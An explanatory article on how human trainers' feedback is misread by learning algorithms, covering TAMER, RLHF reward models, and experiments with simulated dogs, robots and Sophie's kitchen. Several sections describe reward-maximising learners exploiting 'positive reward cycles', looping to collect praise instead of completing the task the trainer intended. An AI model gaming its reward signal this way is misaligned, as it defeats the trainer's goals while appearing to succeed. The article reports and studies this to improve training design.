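# How a human trainer's misunderstanding of a feedback signal degrades what an AI learns

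## What a learning system does with human feedback

People train many AI systems by judging what those systems do. Someone watches a robot, a game character or a chatbot and presses a button for good or bad, gives it a score, or picks the better of two outputs, and a program changes the system's behaviour in response. Researchers have trained simulated dogs, Tetris players and robots this way, and AI companies use a version of it to turn raw language models into assistants. The effect of the feedback depends on how the program uses it, which the people giving it usually can't see. A person can therefore judge the behaviour quite well and still train the system badly, because the program uses the feedback differently from how the person intended.

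A *trainer* is anyone whose feedback changes an AI system's behaviour, whether or not that person knows it. Companies that pay people to judge outputs call them annotators or raters. The *learner* is the AI system, and its *policy* is its current way of choosing an action in each situation. The *feedback signal* is the button press, score or choice that the trainer sends to the learner, and the *learning rule* is the fixed procedure that uses the signal to change the policy.

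In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had people teach a simulated dog to walk to a house. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left edge and along the top. The other four tiles are garden, where the dog should not go, so the right policy is up, up, right, right. Participants rated each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The example used here replaces the slider with two buttons, where "good" sends +1 and "bad" sends −1.

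The dog has gone up twice and stands in the corner. When it turns and steps right, towards the house, the trainer presses "good". This is her only press on this walk. The first two steps seemed too obvious to comment on, and she has looked away by the time the dog reaches the door.

### The press as a reward to add up

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It offers an obvious use for the +1: treat it as a reward, and look for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Researchers call that total the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

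return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. A learner of this kind, a *reward maximiser*, estimates a value Q for each action a in each situation s. The Q-value is the reward that the action brings at once, plus the largest discounted return that the learner can expect afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r₀ + the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

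In every situation the learner then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

With γ set to 0.9, the press during the dog's walk adds 1 to the return from the step the trainer liked, 0.9 to the return from the step before, and 0.81 to the return from the first step. The earlier steps gain because they led to the reward. The last step, through the door, gains nothing because it came after the press. If the dog had gone into the garden and out again before reaching the corner, those steps would have received some credit too. Because the learner counts every press it can expect in future, some patterns of praise make walking in a loop worth more than arriving. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

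This backward flow of credit is what makes the method useful when a programmer writes the rewards. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the example of a reward function that pays −1 for every step and 0 for the step that reaches the goal. The learner can find the route from these rewards alone if γ is 1. With γ at 0, it considers only the immediate reward, so the trainer has to dictate every move.

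The designer sets γ, and the values vary considerably. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. For rewards from a live person, Knox and Stone found earlier projects that used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. Another used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 13 per cent of its full value. No trainer could tell any of this from the buttons. In their own experiments, Knox and Stone told people that faster pressing meant stronger feedback, but not what numbers the two keys sent.

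### The press as a label to predict

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008) introduced in *TAMER* using the game Tetris, does not add up future feedback. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) explain in *How humans teach agents* that a person judging an action has already thought about where it leads, so her press reflects her full judgment of it. Adding future presses would count the consequences twice.

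A TAMER learner therefore builds a model of the trainer's approval, written Ĥ(s, a), and takes whichever action the model rates highest. It describes each situation and action by a set of numbers, the features x, and gives each feature a weight w. In the simplest version the predicted approval is the sum of the features times their weights. When a press h arrives, three lines of arithmetic follow:

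error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × error × xᵢ

next action = the a with the largest Ĥ(s, a)

The number α is a step size that keeps each correction small. Suppose the model has a weight reserved for "step right from the corner", every weight starts at 0, and α is 0.01. When the trainer's +1 arrives, the error is 1, so the predicted approval for that step rises to 0.01. A second +1 would raise it to 0.0199. The prediction may never come close to the +1 that the trainer sends, but *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) explains that this does no harm, because the learner only needs to get the order of the actions right. At the corner, 0.01 is higher than 0, so the dog goes right next time. The two earlier steps gain nothing, so the dog is still guessing at the start.

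Actual implementations are more complicated. The Tetris learner used 46 features, so one press changed the predictions for every piece placement that shared some of those features. When actions come faster than a person can react, TAMER spreads each press over the last few actions. When no press comes, it leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

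To the trainer, TAMER and a common reward maximiser look the same. On their paper's accompanying website, Knox and Stone (2009) list the changes that turn the reward maximiser into TAMER: set γ to 0, always take the top-rated action, replace the programmed reward with the person's key press, skip the update when there is no press, switch off a mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps, and perhaps lower the step size. None of these changes affects the trainer's keys. The website also reproduces the instructions for one group of Tetris trainers. They were told that "p" was positive and "n" negative, that repeated presses added strength, and that they should wait for a piece to land before judging it. They also got two tips on strategy. All of these instructions would also have suited a learner that added up the presses.

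How the trainer gives feedback strongly affects what the system learns. A reward maximiser can learn from a trainer who presses "good" only when the dog enters the house, because over many walks it assigns credit to earlier and earlier steps, back to the start. From the same feedback, TAMER would learn little beyond the final step into the house. TAMER learns very well from a trainer who presses "good" at every correct step. Whether a reward maximiser does too depends on the discount factor γ and on how heavily the trainer punishes wrong turns.

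Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, list interpreting the signal correctly among the main challenges in learning from this kind of feedback. They divide the algorithms into those that treat feedback as a reward and those that treat it as a value, a judgement that already accounts for an action's later consequences. TAMER and COACH both treat it as a value. COACH takes feedback as a measure of how much an action improves on the learner's current behaviour.

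### The choice as evidence about a hidden score

Language models mostly learn from a different signal, the trainer's choice between two answers to the same request. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, developers first use those choices to train a *reward model*, a separate program that predicts how good people would find an output. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors as trainers.

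The reward model gives each output a score r. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the scores so as to shrink the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single choice is

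loss = −log P(the output that the trainer chose)

Suppose the trainer chooses A when both scores are 0. The model had given A a probability of one half, so the loss is 0.69. The correction raises A's score and lowers B's by equal amounts, and its size is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave the trainer's choice, here 0.5. If A ends at 0.5 and B at −0.5, the model now gives A a 73 per cent chance, and the loss falls to 0.31. (In a real network the scores share millions of weights, so they do not move this neatly.) If the model had already favoured A by 3 points, the 0.5 would be only 0.05 for another choice of A, but 0.95 for a choice of B. A click that contradicts those scores therefore moves them about twenty times as much as one that confirms them, whatever the reason for the click.

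The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. A trainer who picks the less bad of two terrible answers sends the same signal as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Christiano and colleagues did let people mark two clips as equally good, which the loss counted as half a vote for each. People could also mark the clips as impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded.

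In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No person judges these answers before they change the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that small errors can grow at this stage. With the usual form of the penalty and a weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 points between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by about seven.

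Reward models are still usually trained this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Bradley–Terry loss as their most common objective, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default. People no longer provide all the preference labels, though. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

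### An argument in four steps

In each of these cases the trainer's meaning never reaches the learner. What arrives is a number or a choice, and the learning rule does the same thing with it whatever the trainer had in mind. That suggests an argument about what goes wrong and what might help:

1. The learner applies a fixed learning rule.
2. Trainers give feedback by a rule of their own.
3. Where the two rules differ, the learner acquires something other than what the trainer intended.
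4. Explaining the signal to trainers brings the two rules closer together.

The trainer's own rule is her *feedback strategy*, which she may never have put into words. It rests partly on her *mental model*, her idea of how the learner works and what her feedback does to it. All four steps are empirical claims, and any of them could be false.

Although a programmer wrote the rule, it would not be fixed in practice if the program could work out, during training, what its trainer's presses meant and adjust its use of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a few attempts at this and suggest more work. A learner that did this reliably would make the trainer's wrong ideas about it mostly harmless. It would still need some built-in assumptions about what people might mean, so it would need testing on trainers whose habits its designers had not foreseen.

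The claim that trainers follow a rule of their own would be wrong if they had no stable rule, or if they followed the algorithm's rule. In the first case, the same person watching the same step twice might press "good" once and "bad" once. The feedback would then be noise to average out, with no consistent meaning to misinterpret. In the second case, trainers might follow the algorithm's rule from the start or adopt it after watching the learner respond for a few minutes. Knox and Stone (2014) acknowledge that people seem to adapt to the algorithm they are training, but advise designers to fit the discount factor to people rather than rely on this adaptation.

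In RLHF, the learning rule contains a *preference model*, an assumption about how people decide which of two behaviours they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that most work assumes people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards, but people may instead judge each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible play. This would matter little if people's choices closely fitted the assumed model without coaching.

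A mismatch need not do the damage that the third step requires. Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective, which the program optimises, from the task objective, what the trainer wants, and observe that a learner can do well on one and badly on the other. It can also do well on both by luck. Ho and colleagues point out that if the lesson is to press a certain lever once, it makes no difference whether the learner treats praise as a reward or as a sign that the action was correct. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), shows that the two readings also coincide for a learner that puts no value on future feedback.

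A mismatch might even be useful. Christiano and colleagues report such a case from Enduro, a driving game in which ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering how to pass other cars. Their contractors tended to favour clips that showed any progress towards passing, which the game's score did not reward, and the learner trained on their choices outperformed the one trained on the score. Many more cases like this would count heavily against the third step, as would evidence that the bad results have another cause. In the game Qbert, real human feedback failed to get the learner past the first level, and the researchers suspect that the short clips were hard to judge. A trainer who fully understands the signal but cannot tell good play from bad will also spoil the data, so an experiment has to distinguish the two problems.

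Explaining to trainers what their feedback does might change nothing. Knox and Stone raise the possibility that some appealing algorithms stay incompatible with human training "even after instruction and practice". Explanation might also make things worse if trainers begin to second-guess their honest judgements.

Trainers might not need an explanation of how the system learns. TAMER, introduced in 2008, was intended to let people train a learner "without any knowledge of the details of the agent's learning process". Christiano and colleagues partly achieved this. On most of their simulated robot tasks, the trainers were contractors who did not know the algorithm and had a task description of one or two sentences, and training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. If that held generally, explaining the algorithm to trainers would help little.

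A fair test of the fourth step would give the explanation to some trainers and withhold it from others, with the same learner and the same task. It would also have to measure both the feedback and the learner's final behaviour, since the trainers' feedback could fit the learning rule more closely without the dog getting better at finding the house.

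## Feedback meant as a message but learned as a reward

The best evidence that trainers follow a rule of their own comes from the experiments with the simulated dog, which Ho and colleagues designed to separate two uses of reward and punishment. In *reinforcement*, a biscuit is an incentive, and the dog repeats a rewarded step to get more. In *communication*, the biscuit is a sign that the step was right, and the trainer expects the dog to use such signs to work out what she wants. A toddler who gets a sweet for using the toilet will probably use it again whether the sweet is an incentive or a sign.

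### A learner that infers what the trainer wants

The reward maximiser, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, is the formal model of a learner under reinforcement. For communication, Ho and colleagues built an *action-signalling* learner. It starts from a list of every policy the trainer might have in mind. On the three-by-three grid there are 2,592 of them, one for each way of giving a direction to the eight tiles outside the house. Feedback then makes some policies more probable than others, by Bayes' rule:

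P(policy | all feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(f₁ | policy) × P(f₂ | policy) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and each f is one response from the trainer: −1 for a shock, −0.5 for a scolding, 0 for doing nothing, +0.5 for praise and +1 for treats. The chance of a response depends on whether the step was right under the policy in question:

P(f | right step) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2f))

P(f | wrong step) = 1 / (1 + exp(2f))

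For praise these come to 0.73 and 0.27. At the start tile the dog can only go up or right. If the trainer is equally likely to want either, one "Good dog!" for going up raises the probability that the trainer wants "up" to 73 per cent, and a second raises it to 88. This learner doesn't add praise to a total, so it gains nothing by going back for more.

### How sensible feedback can pay for a loop

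A reward maximiser does add it to a total. To see what follows, widen the yard by two columns, so that the right route takes six steps: up, up, and four to the right. The trainer praises the first five steps (+0.5 each) and gives treats for the last one, into the house (+1). She also responds sensibly when the dog strays. Suppose it goes up, up and right, turns down into the garden, goes down again, and then steps left out of the garden to where it began. Her responses are

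+0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5

which is a net gain of 1, and the dog can go round again.

Whether the learner should loop forever or walk straight to the house depends on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.9, one lap has a discounted value of 0.96, and looping forever is worth 0.96 / (1 − 0.9⁶), or about 2.04. Walking straight to the house is worth about 2.64, so it is the better choice. With γ at 0.99, looping is worth about 17.0 and the house only 3.40. Looping becomes better when γ rises above about 0.93. Reaching the house gives a reward once and ends the walk, so a learner that gives enough weight to future rewards will keep looping to collect a small reward on every lap.

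The same rewards and penalties allow a shorter loop, in which the dog leaves the garden after one tile. This loop also earns a net reward of 1 per lap, but it takes four steps instead of six, and it is worth more than going to the house even with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan, from the start tile | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the house | 2.64 | 3.40 |
| Six-step loop, forever | 2.04 | 17.0 |
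| Four-step loop, forever | 2.88 | 25.4 |

Each of the trainer's presses correctly answered the question "was that a good step?" Going up from the start is right, entering the garden is wrong, and leaving it is right. The loop yields a positive total reward because the learner adds up answers that she never meant to be added.

Stronger punishment alone can't fix the rewards. If the trainer replaces each scolding in the garden with a shock, the six-step loop nets nothing, but the four-step loop still nets +0.5. Bringing that down to zero would take a penalty of 1.5 for stepping into the garden, and the slider stops at 1. She would have to praise less instead, for example by rewarding only the arrival at the house. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a general difficulty of teaching by incentives. Each reward for a step along the way can accidentally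 make other steps valuable, and the teacher then has to find and punish those steps. A computer program that assigns rewards over the whole yard can avoid the problem by making every loop net zero, but a person responding to one step at a time would need to foresee the loops.

In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues prove more generally that a reward maximiser will not settle on the behaviour a trainer wants if her fixed pattern of feedback contains a positive reward cycle. They define this as a loop that leaves the target route and brings the learner a higher return than following that route would. By this definition, the six-step loop is a positive reward cycle at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9, although its rewards add up to +1 in both cases.

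### What people reward

In their 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues looked for such loops in real people's feedback. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained 24 dogs on the three-by-three grid. Each dog took one step, and together the steps covered every possible move, so the responses give each person's complete feedback strategy. When the researchers added up the responses along the six-step loop, the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20.

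The researchers also grouped people by strategy. Seventeen praised right steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 17 used a strategy that neither account predicts, which the researchers call "state training". They rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. A reward maximiser could exploit this by walking back and forth between two path tiles. Misreading the task doesn't explain the strategy, because only five of these 17 left the house out when they described what the dog should learn. Of the five people in neither group, one gave feedback that would suit a reward maximiser. In 2019, the researchers regrouped the same responses using another measure of similarity and got groups of 15, 16 and 8.

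State training complicates the communication account because the people who used it praised steps in the wrong direction, so they were not simply marking each step as right or wrong. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to think in terms of path and garden rather than individual tiles. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the reinforcement account than for the simplest version of the communication account.

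Discounting is another possible explanation. A trainer who thought that dogs live in the moment, like a learner with γ at 0, could use praise purely as an incentive and do no harm. Ho and colleagues checked this by asking people whether a dog would rather have a given sequence of responses or nothing. Thirty-five of the 39 said that it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is the sequence in the loop. Most trainers, then, were giving feedback that they thought a dog would want overall, though it is less clear that they expected a dog to plan ahead to get it.

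In the 2019 paper's second analysis of the same data, Ho and colleagues used each person's answers about what a dog would accept to judge whether that person's feedback made a loop through the garden rewarding overall. This avoids choosing a discount factor or assuming that a scolding is exactly as bad as praise is good. Again, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that made at least one of the five loops examined rewarding overall. With the discount factor γ set to 0.99, feedback from 38 of the 39 would have led a reward maximiser back to a tile it had already visited.

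The slider might have confused matters by mixing shocks and treats, which look like incentives, with scolding and praise, which are forms of talk. A new experiment gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one, so people seem to use physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

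### Weaning the dog off rewards

A trainer who uses rewards as incentives might start generously and cut back once the dog knows the way, in which case the loops would disappear by themselves. In the second experiment of the 2015 paper, 37 people each trained one dog over eight "game days". The researchers had scripted the dog's movements so that, whatever the trainer did, it improved, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and took the six-step loop on day eight. All the trainers still rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback.

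Rewards for correct steps shrank over the days, and Ho and colleagues suggest that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog. But on the last day, 24 of the 37 trainers still gave the loop a positive total reward, and the average total was +0.67.

Two perfect days may be too few. In a longer version of the experiment, reported in the 2019 paper, 41 people watched the dog walk perfectly for seven days in a row before it took the loop on day twelve. By then the average total for the loop had fallen to +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43 each, and the researchers did not test other loops. They also point out that a trainer who wanted to discourage the loop could have made its total clearly negative, and much sooner.

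Weaning is compatible with both accounts. A trainer managing incentives can stop rewarding the early steps once the dog reliably goes all the way, and a trainer sending messages has less to tell a dog that already knows the route. But the two learners respond differently. When f is 0, both action-signalling formulas give one half, so the action-signalling learner's probabilities don't change. A reward maximiser's estimates fall as the rewards do, and it can eventually drop the behaviour, which psychologists call extinction. In the 2017 paper, Ho and colleagues list this as one of the main reasons people have had trouble training reward-maximising programs, because trainers often withdraw their feedback once the program behaves well.

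### Teaching algorithms that learn

In the experiments so far, nothing the trainer did could change the dog's behavior. In the third set, reported only in the 2019 paper, a real learning algorithm controlled the dog, which could exploit a trainer's praise while she watched. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people in each. Every participant trained one dog for ten game days, and each day ended when the dog reached the house or after ten steps. Five buttons, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, replaced the slider. The instructions said that the dog would learn from the feedback, and that the trainer's bonus depended on how well it later performed on its own.

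Of the six learners, two were action-signalling and four maximised reward. Two of those four were *model-free*, meaning that they built up habits by trial and error, and two were *model-based*, meaning that they had a map of the yard and planned a route from the rewards they had recorded. One learner of each type began with high estimates for steps it had not tried, which encourages exploration, and the other began with estimates of zero.

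To make sure the task was teachable, the researchers first ran 1,000 simulated trainers with each learner, using fixed strategies. One strategy gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards. It eventually taught all six learners, including the action-signalling ones, so a trainer who happened on it would have succeeded with any of the dogs. Praising every correct step worked mainly on the action-signalling learners.

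Real trainers taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They could generally also get the action-signalling learners into the house, but the reward maximisers stayed outside, looping to collect more praise. In the first version, the dog took a random step a fifth of the time, which might have hidden the looping from the trainer. Removing the random steps in the second version did not change the outcome. In the third version, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet, and the action-signalling learners again did better.

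In all three versions, people had less success training the learners that planned than the habit learners, because the planners were better at maximising reward and so at finding the loops that earned it. With Alex, though, the planners caught up faster over the ten days. An assumption about the trainer could also slow learning. One of the two action-signalling learners considered only policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral. In the first version, it did worse than the learner that treated all 2,592 policies as equally likely, because praise on the path initially led it to infer that the goal was to be on the path.

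Trainers did not respond to the exploitation by cutting their praise for the steps before the house. In the first version, praise for these steps was practically the same for reward maximisers and action-signalling learners (p = 0.86), and the planners got slightly more than the habit learners. In the second, people gave reward maximisers slightly more praise for the steps nearest the house, which made looping there more rewarding. With Alex there was no detectable difference. Praise declined over the ten days, but at about the same rate for every learner, so the decline was not a reaction to being exploited.

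This failure to adapt is the strongest evidence that people were not trying to manage the learner's incentives. A trainer might at first believe that dogs are short-sighted, but she has reason to reconsider if the dog keeps turning back at the door. However, each person gave at most 100 responses, so the experiments cannot rule out that someone would adapt after a week with the same learner.

### A misunderstanding, or the wrong algorithm for people?

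The trainers may have misunderstood the learner. Had they known that the dog was adding up its praise, they might have rewarded only the arrival. Alternatively, people may teach in a reasonable way and the algorithm may be unsuited to how they teach. The third set of experiments gives some support to this second explanation, because the same kind of feedback from equally uninformed people was enough to train an action-signalling learner.

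Knox and Stone isolated the algorithm's effect more cleanly. They took feedback that 19 people had given in an earlier study, while training a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and fitted a model of each person's rewards. They then kept the models fixed and varied only the discount factor, γ. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet every learner collected more reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it had become better at its own objective while failing at the trainer's. However, people gave this feedback to a learner with γ at 0, and might have given different feedback to one that valued future rewards.

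Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained a robot live, in a maze where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each of the 42 trainers worked with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6 per cent of the trainers created a profitable loop. In this experiment, though, trainers showed signs of adapting. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that the robot barely reacted to the reward key: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At each discount factor, trainers whose robots reached the goal at least once had given proportionally less reward than those whose robots never did.

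That seems to conflict with the results for the dog, but the evidence is weak. Only seven trainers worked at each of the two highest settings. A robot that wanders also gets more punishment from a trainer whose strategy hasn't changed. If these trainers were adapting, they didn't adapt enough, because the far-sighted robots still did much worse than the short-sighted ones.

Designers can fix much of the problem without involving the trainer. The simplest fix is to lower γ, as most earlier projects had done, but the learner then cannot work out a route from the goal alone. Knox and Stone also found that a robot with γ at 0.99 learned successfully if reaching the goal sent it back to the start and its rewards kept accumulating, instead of the episode ending. In the widened yard, sending the dog straight from the house to the start tile makes the direct route a loop too, with a reward of 3.5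 per lap. At 0.99 that loop is worth about 58, compared with 25.4 for the best loop through the garden, even though the trainer's presses are the same. This fix is fragile. When the robot could update its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as many practical algorithms do, the trainers' generous praise caused trouble again.

People also have good reasons to teach by communicating. In the 2017 paper, Ho and colleagues give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only for the praise, she will stop when he leaves the room. If she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worth doing, she can carry on without him. A message also applies to more than the act that prompted it. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair can infer that the counter above it and the knife on the counter are off limits too. Some evidence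 suggests that children do learn this way. In one study the paper cites, children who had received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended. Trainers who treat a program the same way rely on a method that works on other people.

The case against the algorithm is therefore strong, but it doesn't show whether trainers who understood the learning rule would do better. The participants thought they were teaching a dog or a child, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people teach something they know to be an AI system. They also didn't compare trainers who were told the learning rule with trainers who weren't. The simulated trainers show that knowing the rule could in principle be enough. But Ho and colleagues note that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand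 reinforcement learning. A trainer who knows that the dog adds up its praise still has to notice, while the dog is walking, which of her responses would together create such a cycle.

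## Other meanings trainers give the signal: guidance, encouragement, silence and progress

Most people who trained the simulated dog used praise to comment on the step it had just taken. People also use the same buttons to point to the next step, encourage a struggling learner, or acknowledge its improvement, and sometimes they mean something by not pressing a button.

### Guidance for the next action

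In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, an early study of how untrained people use a reward control, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen contains flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and can be in about 10,000 states. The robot can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another. Trainers could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message (up to +1) or down to send a negative one (down to −1). They trained for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie then completed alone.

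A trainer could also click on an object while sending a reward. The instructions said that this told Sophie what the message was about, but the click had no effect on learning, and the researchers recorded it only to find out what people meant. Sophie was a standard Q-learner, a reward maximiser that updates its estimates after every action, and it credited each reward to the last action.

The instructions described all these messages as feedback. A trainer commenting on the last action would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used, but eight of the 18 trainers did this with fewer than half of their clicks. The researchers also counted rewards for the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions leads to that situation, so they took such a reward to mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave these rewards. In interviews, many trainers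 said they had been trying to show Sophie which object to use.

A Q-learner applies this guidance as a reward for whatever action came before it. Suppose Sophie has just put down the eggs, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1. Sophie's step size was 0.3, so if all the estimates start at 0, the value of putting down the eggs rises to 0.3 while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. If putting down the eggs was a mistake, the trainer has rewarded it. Even so, 17 of the 18 trainers successfully taught the task. The study had no comparison group without guidance, so it can't show how much time the misdirected rewards wasted.

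Many trainers stopped clicking on objects during the session because, as they said in interviews, it didn't seem to work, and they were right. Trainers also gave rewards at an increasing rate over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less feedback as they got used to the task. Over whole sessions, they averaged 0.77 rewards per action. Trainers explained that at some point they had realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie didn't respond at once. Many said Sophie improved in jumps, which is how a Q-learner's progress tends to look to an observer.

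People can therefore correct their mental model of a learner by watching it. But noticing that a control has no effect is easier than working out what effect a control has. The extra rewards were also poorly timed, since a Q-learner benefits more from rewards early in training.

To use guidance, an algorithm must link it to a particular future action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, changed TAMER so that a robot announces its next move, saying "left" or "right" aloud while it finishes the current one. Two buttons judge the current action and two more judge the announced one. The program applies a press on the second pair to the announced action, in the situation predicted for that moment, and adds it to the same training data as the other presses. The trainer can therefore object to a bad move before the robot makes it. The paper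 describes a prototype and does not report testing whether the extra buttons improved learning. The trainer also still has to choose the right pair of buttons.

### Encouragement

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards Sophie's trainers gave were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so good performance doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to motivate the robot, and several trainers said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on punishment, because a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward and so may have seemed to be ignoring it. The study can't separate these explanations.

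Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) found the same tendency in a small pilot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. They showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy, with equal numbers of successes and failures. Positive responses outnumbered negative ones by 1.71 to 1 when the robot had a plain face and by 2.65 to 1 when it had a cute one, though the difference between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061). Many participants seemed to feel for the robot, and encouraged it or remarked that it "is trying his best".

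The effect of encouragement on learning depends on how evenly the trainer spreads it. If she adds 0.2 to every response, TAMER is unaffected, because the predicted approval of every action rises equally and their ranking stays the same. But a reward maximiser can collect the extra 0.2 forever by never finishing the task, which is a simple case of a positive reward cycle. To make finishing worthwhile, the last step would need an additional reward of at least 0.6 with Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, or 19.8 with a discount factor of 0.99. Sophie's low discount factor may partly explain why so much positive feedback did so little harm. Uneven encouragement can distort what TAMER learns. For example, a trainer who consoles the robot after its mistakes raises the predicted approval of those mistakes.

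Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for undeserved praise automatically. Their version of TAMER keeps a score for the trainer, which falls when she praises an action that a programmed reward marks as poor. Once the score is low enough, the program randomly turns some of her praise into punishment. In a small grid game where two thirds of the feedback was positive, this worked better than ordinary TAMER, although the learner's total reward stayed below zero in all ten episodes. A more basic limitation is that the method needs a programmed reward that already distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and a learner with such a reward has much less need of a trainer. Thomaz and colleagues planned to give encouragement and guidance their own controls in the next version of Sophie's game.

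### Silence

Recording a trainer's silence as 0 doesn't show what she means by it. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that a learner could keep the same action because 0 is better than −1, or try another because +1 was available.

They studied this with a virtual dog that chases rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog runs towards one of the four sides. The trainer can reward it, punish it or do nothing. The dog's choice doesn't affect where the next rat appears, so there are no loops to exploit. A longer account of the work, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), sorts training sessions into four strategies, according to what the trainer did more than half the time.

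| Strategy | After a right action | After a wrong action | Volunteers' sessions | Paid online workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Silence usually means "wrong" from a reward-focused trainer and "right" from a punishment-focused one. The volunteers and the online workers differed greatly, probably in part because the researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training communities. Many dog trainers learn to reward good behaviour and avoid punishment, and in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The figures for online workers leave out sessions in which the learner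 got less than half of the task right. Replacing the dog with a robot, or a snake with an arrow, made no significant difference to people's strategies.

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she thinks is right and μ₋ after one she thinks is wrong, and she misjudges an action with probability ε. The chance of silence is then

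P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

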